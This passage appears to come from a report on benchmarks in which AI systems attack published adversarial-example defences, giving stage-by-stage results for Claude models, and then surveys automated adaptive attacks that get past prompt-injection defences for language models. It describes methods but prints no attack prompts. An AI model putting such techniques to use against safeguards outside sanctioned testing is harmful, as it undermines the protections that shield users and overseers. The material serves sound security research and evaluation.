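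The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences from real research code, and another 24 that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. The AI system receives the defence's code, a limit on the change and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half of its clean accuracy. This is a demanding standard for the attacker, and the adversarially trained network from 2017 stays just above the threshold, with 44.04% accuracy under attack and 87.14% on clean images.

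In the first results, from March 2025, the best system for real code was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which defeated 11 of the 51 defences. It worked through four stages, and the number of defences at each shows where it got stuck:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 |
| Obtain usable gradients | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

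Most of the systems' failures came before the attack itself. No system defeated any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library, because the systems kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. The systems also never found a way around masked gradients, which experts consider the most important part of the job.

The results improved within months. In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 defeated 30% of the real defences, and that several systems together defeated 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Newer models would probably do better. However, the benchmark can only show that a defence is weak, because a defence that survives may be robust or its code may be hard to run.

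Automated attacks have advanced further against defences for language models, where the usual threat is *prompt injection*, meaning instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used AI coding assistants to study the code of three published defences and write attacks against them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. The adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo* (2026) got past four of five defences that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents started from a library of existing attack algorithms and developed new ones that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. The paper recommends this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence.

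For image detectors, that standard would first require working code. Seven of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined in 2017 came without code. *AutoAdvExBench* selected 211 papers on defences with public code, but could run the defences from only 46 of them.
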